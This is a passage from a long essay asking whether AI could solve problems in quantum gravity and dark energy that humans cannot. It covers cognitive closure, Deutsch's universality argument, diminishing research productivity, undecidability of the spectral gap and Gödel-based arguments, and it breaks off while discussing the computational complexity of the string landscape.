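For quantum gravity, more intelligence could help most with the mathematics. Someone has to complete string theory or loop quantum gravity, or find something better, and prove that the result is consistent and reduces to Einstein's theory. This work requires no observations, though it could still be too hard for people or machines. Showing that the finished theory describes our universe will require a test that nobody can yet carry out, unless the theory explains some number that physicists already have.

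Missing ideas and missing evidence are easier to separate for dark energy. Explaining why the energy of empty space is so small requires a new idea, while finding out whether dark energy changes over time requires new telescope observations. Without that data, even a theorist with unlimited intelligence would be almost as stuck as everyone else on the second question.

Progress on dark energy depends mostly on new evidence, but a good analyst can also get more out of existing data. The DESI collaboration's 2026 quasar measurement was twice as precise as an earlier one from the same observations, because the collaboration had learned to use the whole pattern of absorption and not just the distance scale that serves as a ruler. With three years of data, the measurement was more precise than DESI's designers had planned for five. The recalibrated Dark Energy Survey sample shares 1,718 supernovae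 with the old one, and reanalyzing them was enough to change the apparent case against the cosmological constant. AI systems may well be good at this sort of work, so the weak reading of the question, that they would reach an answer sooner than people, is quite plausible here.

More intelligence could also help with the design of experiments. The proposals to entangle two diamonds and to time photons from distant gamma-ray bursts were ideas about where to get evidence, and they improved the prospects of quantum gravity more than a somewhat larger collider would have. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published dozens of designs for gravitational-wave detectors that a search algorithm had found. In simulations, many of them were more sensitive than the best human designs. Farmer wants AI to do this more systematically for quantum gravity. For each surviving theory, it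 would work out what signals to expect and how precisely they must be measured, then sort the possible tests into those for a university bench, an observatory or an accelerator and those that are not feasible in practice.

After that, somebody still has to build the instrument. More than 900 researchers have worked on DESI, according to Innovate UK's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. In the same article, Carlos Frenk of Durham University recalls that ten years ago he would have thought it a fantasy to measure the universe's expansion to one percent. People reached that precision with better lenses, optical fibres and years of clear nights. A more capable intelligence might have designed the instrument faster, but it would still have needed years of clear nights to collect the data.

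## Can there be theories that no human mind could find or grasp?

A better instrument can supply missing evidence but not a missing idea. On the strict reading, human minds could never supply the idea either, or could never grasp it if something else did. Defenders of this view rarely set out the argument in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People think with their brains, which evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.
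2. Every other species has things it cannot think, however long it tries.
3. Humans are one more species, so there are truths that humans cannot think either.
4. The truth about quantum gravity, or about dark energy, is one of these.

Hardly anyone disputes the biology. The argument is weaker when applied to humans rather than other species, and weaker still when applied to quantum gravity and dark energy rather than to truths in general. Three thinkers, none of them a physicist, developed the general argument between 1975 and 1989.

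### Mysteries, boundedness and closure

In 1975 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He thinks people do science with a mental faculty that has an inborn structure, and that any such structure imposes limits. The genes that make an embryo grow arms and legs also keep it from growing wings, and Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, expects thinking to be limited in the same way. No amount of training teaches rats to run a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, because they have no concept of a prime. Chomsky considers it a truism that human minds have limits too. He adds that what counts as a mystery depends on the species, since bees do by instinct what baffles people.

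In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) made a broader claim: any finite thinking system must have some structure of its own, which restricts what it can represent. He called this epistemic boundedness. He argued that perception depends on modules, inborn systems that each handle one kind of input, and that general thought is bounded even though it probably does not depend on them. Epistemic boundedness applies to machines as much as to people, so it gives no reason to expect that an AI would succeed where humans fail.

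The term "cognitive closure" comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who defined it in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. The theory itself may be ordinary, just as ultraviolet light is ordinary even though human eyes cannot see it. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It might notice that iron rusts and want to know why, but it could never understand the simple answer because it could not form the idea of an atom.

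McGinn thought that people are in this position about consciousness. He argued that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but that people have only two ways to look for it. They can look inward, where they find experiences but no sign of how these depend on the brain, or they can study the brain, where they find tissue and signals but no experiences. He concluded that people cannot form a concept of this property.

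None of the three was writing about quantum gravity. McGinn, who coined the term for the strict reading, came closest. He suggested in a footnote that the most abstruse physics, including parts of quantum theory and cosmology, might fall "just within the bounds of human intelligibility".

### From apes to humans

The comparison with animals leaves out several things that humans have and monkeys lack. It is still persuasive, because a monkey does not notice what it is missing, and if humans had similar gaps, things would presumably seem to us much as they do now.

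People can make up for missing abilities with tools, as they do when they fly in aircraft. Chomsky himself grants that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees with sophisticated instruments. People can also understand abilities they lack. Humans cannot navigate like bees by instinct, but the biologist Karl von Frisch worked out how bees use the Sun as a compass and tell each other where food is.

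Humans may also have crossed a threshold that no other species has reached. In *The end of science?* (2020), the philosophers Boudry and Vlerick and the physicist Edis compare animals to adding machines and humans to computers. An adding machine cannot put a list of names in alphabetical order, no matter how long it runs. A digital computer contains similar parts, but given enough memory and time, it can carry out any procedure that someone can write as a program. A small change in design greatly expanded what the machine could do. If language and writing did something similar for humans, the limits of apes tell us little about our own. Boudry and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, but until it is ruled out, the inference from apes is weak.

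The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a simpler objection in a debate that Maarten Boudry recounts in The Conversation. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it will never wonder about it either. Humans can ask why quantum mechanics and general relativity do not fit together, and they have spent decades making the question more exact. Boudry doubts that humans could fully understand a question and yet never be able to find its answer.

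McGinn's puzzled mind is meant to show that there could be theories no human could find or grasp, and Fermat's Last Theorem is a real example that comes close. A child of twelve can understand the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it, and Andrew Wiles's proof runs to over a hundred pages that most adults could never follow. So a person can understand a question without being able to understand the answer. I see no obvious reason why a whole species should be different, although in Fermat's case at least some people could follow the proof and vouch for it to the rest.

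Boudry also asks his readers to imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found apes whose brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and might well have reported that these apes could never understand curved spacetime. Human brains have hardly changed since then, yet Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of spacetime. The story shows that it is easy to underestimate a species from its biology, but humans may still have limits, because the aliens could have been wrong about spacetime and right that we could never understand something else.

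### From some truths to these truths

Even if some truths are beyond human minds, someone who holds the strict reading still has to explain why quantum gravity should be among them. The usual argument is that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing prepared them to think about the Planck scale.

Natural selection did not prepare human minds to understand lengths of 10⁻³⁵ metres. But it did not prepare them to understand atoms, which are about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, or the distances of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres that the Large Hadron Collider probes. Physicists still went from Max Planck's first hint of quantum mechanics in 1900 to a working theory in about 25 years. That would have been impossible if remoteness from daily life put a subject out of reach, so such remoteness is a poor basis for predicting which theories humans can find.

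McGinn's reasons for thinking that consciousness is beyond us do not carry over to physics. Boudry and colleagues describe a conjecture from his later work that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which these combine. He thinks that consciousness cannot be understood in this way. But this method has been very successful in physics. Strings are simple elements that combine according to laws, and so are the discrete units of space in loop quantum gravity. The right theory might be of a quite different kind, in which case McGinn's conjecture could apply, but at present there is no particular reason to expect that.

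The remaining evidence is the long record of failure. McGinn considered the same kind of evidence about consciousness, which has baffled people for far longer, and found it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". The evidence is even weaker for quantum gravity, because physicists have had almost no relevant data.

### Could people run any thought that a machine could?

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, rejects the idea of a ceiling on human understanding. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) builds on a simple machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. With the right program and enough tape, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Deutsch argues that such a universal computer can also simulate any physical process, including the working of a human, alien or machine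 brain. Anything a superior mind does therefore amounts to a program, and a person with pencil and paper could in principle follow every step. By this argument, superior minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both.

Deutsch concludes that humans are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any mind could create. When John Horgan asked him about consciousness for Scientific American, Deutsch said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, Horgan objects that Deutsch contradicts himself by wanting science to solve the deepest mysteries and yet never run out of them. But these aims are compatible, just as someone counting upwards will eventually reach any given whole number even though there is no last one.

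Chomsky's reply is better. He points out that progress can be infinite and still have limits, just as there are infinitely many English sentences but none of them is Greek. He is right that endless progress in science would not guarantee its completeness, but this does not fully answer Deutsch's argument, because a universal computer can do everything that any other computer can, which is more than doing infinitely many things. However, Deutsch has not shown that the human ability to invent explanations is universal in the same way as the human ability to follow rules.

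Rees had a different reply in an essay of 2017. He accepted that any process may be computable but denied that computing something is the same as comprehending it. His example was the Mandelbrot set, a shape that comes from a single short rule. Pick a number c, start from z = 0, and keep replacing z with

z² + c

If c is −1, the results alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 belongs to the set. If c is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing without limit, so 1 does not belong. Each complex number marks a point on a plane, and when a computer applies this rule to complex numbers, the points that belong to the set form a shape with endlessly fine spirals and filaments. Nobody who knew only the rule could picture that shape the way they can picture a circle.

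Rees is right that following a rule is not understanding. A person could, in principle, work through the rules of a language model by hand and learn nothing about what the model was working on. At one arithmetic step a second, this would take more than 30,000 years a word, because a model with half a trillion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses in its calculations) does about a trillion steps for every word it produces.

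But his example also shows that people can understand a shape rather well without being able to hold all of it in mind. Early computer images of the Mandelbrot set seemed to show separate islands. In the 1980s Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that it is all in one piece, and Mitsuhiro Shishikura later proved that its edge is so crinkled that it has dimension two, like a solid area.

Deutsch's argument also works better for following a theory than for finding one. In principle, a patient person could find any theory by writing out every possible string of symbols and testing each one. But an alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of a thousand symbols, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No one could test that many strings, so people and machines both need some way of guessing well. If human guesses tend to miss a certain kind of theory, humans might die out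 before finding one of that kind, even though finding it is possible in principle. Deutsch therefore makes a fair case against an absolute barrier, but not against one that humans would never overcome in practice.

### Using a theory that nobody can picture

Much of this disagreement comes from using "understand" for two achievements that Boudry and colleagues separate. People have representational access to some part of the world if they can produce an accurate theory of it, and imaginative understanding if they can also grasp that theory intuitively.

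A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can see one, but anyone can check how many corners and edges it has. Dragging a point sideways makes a line, dragging the line makes a square, and dragging the square makes a cube. Dragging the cube in a direction at right angles to all the others makes a tesseract. Each drag doubles the number of corners, so a cube has 8 and a tesseract has 16. It also doubles the number of edges and adds one new edge for every corner that moved. A cube has 12 edges, so a tesseract has 2 × 12 + 8 = 32.

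Quantum mechanics is the same on a grander scale. Suppose that an electron can reach a spot on a screen through either of two slits. The theory gives each route an amplitude, a complex number, and the probability that the electron arrives is

P = |a₁ + a₂|²

If the two amplitudes are equal and opposite, P is zero, so no electrons reach the spot when both slits are open, even though they would with either slit open alone. Physicists can calculate exactly where this will happen, and experiments agree with them, but nothing in ordinary life behaves this way. Boudry and colleagues point out that a different version of the mathematics gives the same predictions without amplitudes, using something like a probability that can be negative. Physicists do not try to agree on which version is the true picture.

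Boudry and colleagues use this to pose a dilemma for Chomsky and McGinn. If humans are "closed" to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with an extremely accurate theory and is far less alarming than it seemed. If humans are not closed to it, then total bafflement is poor evidence of closure, because physicists feel it about a subject they have mastered. Vlerick and Boudry had already made this point about McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They argue that he sets out to show that people cannot find the true theory of consciousness, but mostly describes how baffled people feel when they try to make sense of it.

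Imaginative understanding can also improve. A student of quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even simple results. An expert often knows roughly what the answer will be, or feels that something is wrong with a calculation before finding the mistake. Boudry and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to analogy. The uncertainty principle, for example, is easier to accept as a fact about waves. A very short sound has no definite pitch, because pitch is a rate of vibration and there are too few vibrations to count. In quantum mechanics, momentum corresponds to a wave's pitch, so a particle in a very definite place has no definite momentum. Analogies can also build on each other. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which Isaac Newton had explained by imagining a cannon on a very high mountain, firing a ball so fast that it never lands.

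Chomsky reads the history of physics differently. Galileo and Descartes thought that understanding something meant seeing how it could work as a machine, with parts that push on each other. Newton's gravity acted across empty space with nothing to do the pushing, which Newton himself considered absurd. Chomsky argues that scientists never resolved this problem, but gave up on making the world intelligible, settled for intelligible theories of it, and eventually forgot that they had wanted more. If he is right, humans reached a limit of their understanding in 1687, when Newton published his theory of gravity.

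General relativity removed the action at a distance that Newton found absurd. In Einstein's theory, matter affects the spacetime where it is, and the effect spreads from place to place at the speed of light. The unease about action at a distance turned out to be a sign of a flaw in Newton's theory, which a human later fixed. Chomsky could fairly answer that curved spacetime isn't a machine either, and that nobody can picture it. But then the limit he describes concerns one seventeenth-century idea of what understanding is, and quantum gravity would be no harder to understand in this sense than the rest of modern physics.

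### Bare brains and extended ones

People who compare humans with apes usually picture a single brain working without help. Boudry and colleagues think the limits of such a brain are real but uninteresting, because nobody does physics that way. Scientists extend their thinking with outside aids, or scaffolding, such as writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people. No one can hold the Earth's climate in mind, but climate scientists can model it. Physicists together understand every detail of how the Higgs boson was discovered, though probably none of them does alone.

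New kinds of scaffolding keep appearing, and people can combine them without obvious limit. Boudry and colleagues therefore think that anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond humans should have to show that no combination of aids would help, including aids that nobody has invented yet. That is very hard to show, but it is fair to demand it of someone as confident as McGinn. Still, the lack of such a proof doesn't mean that the right combination exists. New aids could keep extending human understanding without ever bringing some theories within reach, just as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … grows with every term but never passes 1.

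The strict claim about finding depends on whether an AI counts as scaffolding. If it does, then humans have found whatever an AI finds, with its help, and the claim fails automatically. If it doesn't, we need to decide where a tool ends and another mind begins. It might be sensible to draw the line according to where the central idea comes from. A program that carries out steps a physicist has chosen extends the physicist's mind, much as a telescope extends the eye. A system that comes up with the central idea by itself does what humans, on the strict reading, cannot do. Most work with AI falls between these cases, so the line will often be blurred.

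### When every step costs more

Boudry and colleagues also distinguish hard limits from soft ones. A hard limit stops everyone at the same point, while a soft limit makes each step take more effort than the last without ever making the next one impossible. They think that if science ever stalls, it will be because of a soft limit. This counts against the strict reading but favors the practical one, which only requires that humans without AI would be too slow.

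Planck complained that every advance in science makes the next one harder. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, turned the complaint into a theory in his 2009 paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man*. People must learn what is already known before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. Newcomers can train for longer, or they can specialize more narrowly and work in bigger teams. Jones found both in US patent records from the late twentieth century. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, and the size of their teams by about 17 percent a decade. In a separate study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, he found that the average age at which they did their best work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

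Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured the results of all this effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields and in some areas of medicine. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. At that rate, a country would need a thousand times as many researchers after 130 years just to keep growing at the same pace. Human populations can't supply that many researchers, but AI systems might if they could do the same work.

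Critics have questioned what these figures measure. Bloom and his colleagues count progress in percentages, so going from 10 billion to 20 billion transistors counts the same as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity has historically risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If he is right, part of the decline comes from the choice of measure. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed the patents of US firms over 46 years and found that researchers were producing more patents each, with little sign of a long-run fall even in high-quality ones. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and a firm may file more of them for legal reasons. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu offer another explanation for the decline, which is that research draws in people who are less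 good at it as it expands.

None of this work measures progress in fundamental physics. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen tried to in 2018 by asking 93 physicists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and pick the more important one. The physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest and those from later decades lower, even though far more physicists were working by then. But the simplest explanation for the pattern is that quantum mechanics could be discovered only once, and physicists have also had longer to see the importance of older discoveries.

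There is also evidence that a new theory can lighten the burden. In 2011 Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that the share of prize-winning physics done by people of 30 or younger rose to a peak of about 31 percent in 1923, as quantum mechanics was taking shape, and dropped close to zero by 2000. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he found the first version of the theory in 1925. When the old ideas fail, newcomers don't have to learn as much, and they have less to unlearn than established physicists do. If quantum gravity needs a similar break with old ideas, we can't infer much about how long it will take from the average effort needed to improve a transistor.

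I therefore think soft limits give the practical reading its best support, though only moderate support. They could certainly delay quantum gravity by decades. Whether they could delay it beyond any realistic time depends on how severe they are, which nobody can measure before getting past them. An essay on the limits of physics, *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), adds that delay can become permanent, because a society may need to solve one problem to remain able to solve others.

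### What would count as evidence

Many things slow physics down, so slow progress alone is not evidence of closure. Vlerick and Boudry list three conditions that a case of closure must meet. The obstacle must lie in human minds rather than in the world, it must exist in principle and not just for lack of time or money, and it must be complete, so that people cannot reach any true theory of the matter.

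Quantum gravity does badly on all three. Experiments fall far short of the Planck energy, which would hinder a machine just as much. Nobody has shown that people couldn't resolve the remaining mathematical difficulties given enough time. And people already have a partial theory, which predicts a tiny quantum correction to Newton's law. Dark energy does no better. Finding out whether it changes takes telescopes, and only the unexplained size of Λ looks as if it might require a theory beyond human minds.

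Boudry and colleagues suspect that trying to prove no human will ever find a certain theory leads to a paradox. The proof would require knowing a good deal about the theory, and someone who knew that much would hardly be closed to it. Their argument is not quite conclusive, because mathematicians do sometimes prove that a method will never reach a goal. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that a compass and an unmarked ruler alone cannot divide every angle into three equal parts. He could prove this because the rules say exactly which steps are allowed. Nobody has a list of the steps a human mind can take, and every new piece of scaffolding would add to it.

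The clearest evidence would probably come from an AI. Suppose it produced a theory of quantum gravity that explained the mass of the electron and predicted several new effects, which experimenters then found. Suppose also that the best physicists, after decades of study with the AI as their tutor, still could not use the theory themselves or tell a correct version from one with a deliberate mistake in it. That would be a good reason to think the theory is beyond human understanding. It would not show that humans could never have found it, since people sometimes write down equations before they understand them, as Planck did in 1900.

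The strict reading is therefore hard to confirm scientifically. A human could refute it by solving quantum gravity, but another century of failure would be only weak evidence for it.

### Questions that nobody can ask

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more interested in questions that, unlike those discussed so far, people can't even put into words. In an excerpt from his essay published by the institute, he starts with his dog, which can fetch a ball but surely has no inkling of many human ideas. In the longer version, Wolpert (2022) goes down to the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that doesn't even know what a question is. He asks whether there might be something as far beyond questions as questions are beyond whatever goes on in a paramecium.

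This avoids Dennett's objection, because Wolpert does not claim that humans understand a question whose answer is beyond them. It also makes his argument less relevant to quantum gravity, a question people have been asking since the 1930s. At most, it is the wrong question. In the late nineteenth century, physicists tried to measure how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the substance they thought carried light waves. They could state the problem exactly and had excellent instruments, but the problem had no answer because there is no ether. "How does one quantize spacetime?" may also have no answer because it assumes something false. But physicists got from the ether to relativity less than twenty years after the most famous of those measurements, without any change to their brains, so humans may be able to replace this question with a better one too.

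Wolpert also distrusts the means by which people think. He calls human language horribly limited and asks whether mathematics, which people ultimately state in language, is limited too. Every written proof or theory is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. One can list all such strings, shortest first, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all the real numbers, so nearly all real numbers have no finite description. It is very unlikely that every truth about the world can be expressed in the kind of string that humans can write.

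It might be luck, or nature might be simple enough. Physicists have at least never needed an infinite string, because measurements have limited precision and a finite formula can always match them closely enough. Wolpert looks to contact with an alien intelligence, or to a computer that could explore what its makers cannot conceive, as a way to escape these limits. Such a computer might get around a limit set by the habits of human language, but not one set by finite strings themselves, because a digital computer works only with finite strings.

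## Which questions would defeat a machine as well?

Computers and people share other limits besides finite strings. Some problems have no mechanical procedure that solves every case, and for others every known procedure would take far longer than the age of the universe. If people fail to solve such a problem, the failure is not due to a specifically human weakness, so it cannot show that physics needs a non-human mind.

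### What "undecidable" means

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, meaning no fixed list of mechanical steps, gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which Turing found in 1936. The task is to determine whether a given program with a given input will ever stop. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow or never.

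Suppose a program H could always tell correctly whether any program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input. D uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If H answers yes, D runs forever, and if H answers no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answered, so H is wrong about D. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist. An AI system is also a program, so the proof applies to it however intelligent it is.

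Undecidability in Turing's sense only applies to problems with infinitely many cases. A single yes-or-no question, such as whether dark energy is constant, is always decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which.

Kurt Gödel showed that single statements can be undecidable in another sense. In 1931 he proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a machine could list, leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026), the logician Rachael Alvir stresses that such a statement is undecidable only relative to one system. Mathematicians can settle it in a larger system, though that system will have undecidable statements of its own.

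### A question about matter that no algorithm can answer

The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. A material with a gap must absorb at least a certain amount of energy to leave its lowest state, while a gapless material has no such minimum because its possible energies form a continuous range. Much of a material's behaviour near absolute zero depends on whether it has a gap. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can determine this for every material one might describe.

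They considered a square grid of particles in which each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. For every whole number n, they built a rule that makes the grid's lowest-energy state encode a computer running on the input n. That state is a quantum superposition of all the steps of the computation, and the rule raises its energy if the computer stops at one of those steps.

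A single computation adds too little energy to matter in a large grid, so Cubitt and colleagues needed many copies. They used a set of tiles that Raphael Robinson designed in 1971, which fit together only in a pattern that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes. A copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square. If the computer stops on input n, the number of squares big enough for it to finish grows with the area of the grid, and the small energies add up. Cubitt and colleagues then made the gap depend on this total energy. If the computer stops, the gap is at least 1 in the model's units, and if it never stops, there is no gap. An algorithm that could always determine whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

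The result also holds in Gödel's sense, meaning that for some materials of this kind, the usual axioms of mathematics do not settle whether a gap exists. Cubitt and colleagues could not identify such a material, and they did not show that any famous open problem about gaps is undecidable. People and machines can still solve individual cases, as physicists have often done.

### What infinite size means for real matter

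The theorem is about an infinite grid, and real materials are finite. A finite piece has a finite list of energies, which a computer could in principle calculate. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) mentions a claim that this makes the theorem meaningless, but that seems too strong. For just 100 particles with two states each, the calculation involves a table with about 10³⁰ rows and as many columns, and a visible crystal has far more particles. So physicists study small samples and assume that larger ones behave similarly.

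In these models, the assumption fails. As the grid grows, it looks more and more gapless, until at some size a gap of 1 suddenly appears. No algorithm can work out that size in general from the description of the material. *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015) describes related models that look like ordinary classical matter below a threshold size and become strongly quantum above it. In one class of them, the threshold grows faster than any computable function as the number of possible states per particle increases. A real sample would still have a definite behaviour that experimenters could measure, but they could not rely on it to predict how a larger sample would behave.

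It is doubtful whether any real material is like this. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, and the particles need an enormous number of possible states. A later version for a one-dimensional chain of particles is extremely fragile. Special marker particles divide the chain into segments. Each marker adds half a unit of energy, while each segment subtracts half a unit plus an extra amount that shrinks very rapidly with the segment's length. The half units cancel exactly, so the tiny extra amounts determine how the chain divides.

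Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, added a small energy penalty ε to each marker. Beyond a certain length, the penalty is larger than the bonus, so long segments no longer lower the energy. A computer can then determine whether there is a gap by checking a finite number of chain lengths. This works for any ε above zero, however small. Lucia was also an author of the original one-dimensional proof. Nobody knows whether the two-dimensional result is equally fragile, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that such a simple change would overturn it, because Robinson's tiles hold the pattern rigidly in place.

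Undecidability also arises in quantum gravity. In 1986 Robert Geroch and James Hartle examined versions of the theory that make predictions by adding up contributions from every possible shape of four-dimensional spacetime. No algorithm can always tell whether two descriptions give the same shape, so no program can list all the shapes without repeats. In *Goedel and Physics*, the cosmologist John Barrow discusses their example and notes that such cases concern particular calculations, not the laws of physics. Physicists could have the right law and still be unable to work out some of its consequences.

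### Does Gödel rule out a theory of everything?

Some physicists think undecidability does threaten the laws. Hawking came round to this view: in a 2002 talk, he speculated that physicists would never find an ultimate theory and mentioned Gödel's work as a reason, according to Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*. The most sweeping version comes from Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. Their argument goes as follows:

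1. A theory of quantum gravity has to explain how spacetime itself arises, so it must be a set of axioms from which an algorithm can derive spacetime and everything in it.
2. The axioms must be finite in number, consistent, and rich enough to include arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem applies to them.
3. Some true statements about the world therefore do not follow from the axioms, and no purely algorithmic theory of everything is possible.
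4. A complete theory needs "non-algorithmic understanding", which they represent by adding a label, T, that marks statements as true even when no algorithm could derive them.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so the universe cannot be a simulation.

The third step is the weakest. Gödel's theorem guarantees unprovable statements about whole numbers, but not about physics. In 2004 Dyson used the theorem to argue that physics is inexhaustible, and the logician Solomon Feferman corrected him in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Feferman agreed that a theory containing arithmetic would leave some arithmetical statements undecided, but pointed out that its specifically physical laws could still be complete. Dyson accepted the correction. Faizal and colleagues suggest that the unprovable statements include facts about the microscopic states of black holes, but they do not derive this. They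 formally define a true statement as one that holds for the natural numbers, so their definition concerns the arithmetical statements that Feferman had distinguished from physical laws.

They also rely on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which they wrongly take to mean that any sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. The theorem only limits proofs that something is complex, and a complex statement can still be easy to prove. For example, the statement that a number with a billion random digits equals itself is as complex as the number, since nobody can write it much more briefly, but its proof is trivial.

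A world can have a complete law and still contain undecidable questions, as John Conway's Game of Life shows. The game takes place on a grid of squares, each live or empty. At every step, a live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and an empty square becomes live if it has exactly three. Patterns of squares can act as computers, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. In *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, McCarthy (2004) imagined physicists who live inside such a world. They could complete their fundamental physics by discovering the rule, but they would never finish their mathematics.

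The Game of Life also provides an answer to the argument about simulation. In *Provability vs. Execution*, a comment written as a personal project, Redden (2025) distinguishes what one can prove about a process from what one can run. A computer can always work out the next step of the game by counting neighbours, without determining how the game ends. Faizal and colleagues would have to show that getting from one moment to the next in nature requires solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence that it does.

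Kiefer himself draws a more modest conclusion, arguing that unless spacetime is discrete, physicists can never decide whether a given theory is the final one. In Wolchover's article, he blames the undecidability of the spectral gap on the assumption that atoms inhabit a continuum. But the particles in that proof sit on a discrete grid, and the undecidability comes from having infinitely many of them. The Game of Life is also discrete and still has undecidable questions, so discrete spacetime would not be enough to eliminate them.

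Faizal and colleagues support the remaining step, the fourth, with an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human thought is not an algorithm, because human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove. If the argument were right, undecidability would be a reason to expect humans to succeed where machines fail. Khan (2026), in a supportive letter titled *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, urges them to say that this understanding belongs to nature itself and not mainly to humans. But neither version gives physicists a way to find out which statements T marks as true. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), a blog essay, objects that appealing to such an undefined idea means giving up on physics.

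The Lucas–Penrose argument has a well-known flaw. A person can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if they know that the system's axioms are consistent. A machine can prove that if the axioms are consistent, the statement is true, and people usually have no better way than a machine to be certain that the axioms are consistent. So the argument gives no good reason to think that people or machines can get past undecidability.

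### Too many universes to search

An algorithm that can solve a problem may still take too long. The best-known example in this part of physics comes from string theory, which needs six dimensions of space beyond the three we see. In the usual picture, these extra dimensions are curled up too small to notice. Fields can thread the holes in this curled-up space, and the amount threading each hole comes in whole numbers. Each choice of numbers gives a different kind of universe with its own value of Λ. String theorists call the collection the landscape, and a common estimate of its size is 10⁵⁰⁰.

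If 500 whole numbers describe a universe and each can have 10 values, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ combinations a second for the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, would test roughly 10³⁶ of them.

The computer would not have to try every universe. If Λ is spread evenly over values up to the Planck scale, about one universe in 10¹²⁰ has a Λ as small as ours, so there should be about 10³⁸⁰ such universes. But a random search would take about 10¹²⁰ trials to find one, 10⁸⁴ times as many as the computer had made.

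A search can be cleverer than that, but *Computational complexity of the landscape I* (Denef and Douglas, 2006) shows that in simple models the search is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick method that always solved an NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

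In one of the simplest models, each of many fields has two possible energies, and the task is to choose one from each so that the total is almost zero. This is like splitting a set of weights between the two pans of a scale so that the pans nearly balance. Checking a split only takes addition, but there are 16 ways to split five weights, and each added weight doubles that number.

### Why hard problems are sometimes easy

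In *Fast Optimization Algorithms and the Cosmological Constant*, Bao, Bousso and colleagues (2017) generated a random model of this kind with a billion fields and found a combination with a Λ of order 10⁻¹²⁰ in Planck units, about as small as the real one. The number of combinations in their model has some 300 million digits. They could not have tried them one by one, so they used better algorithms.

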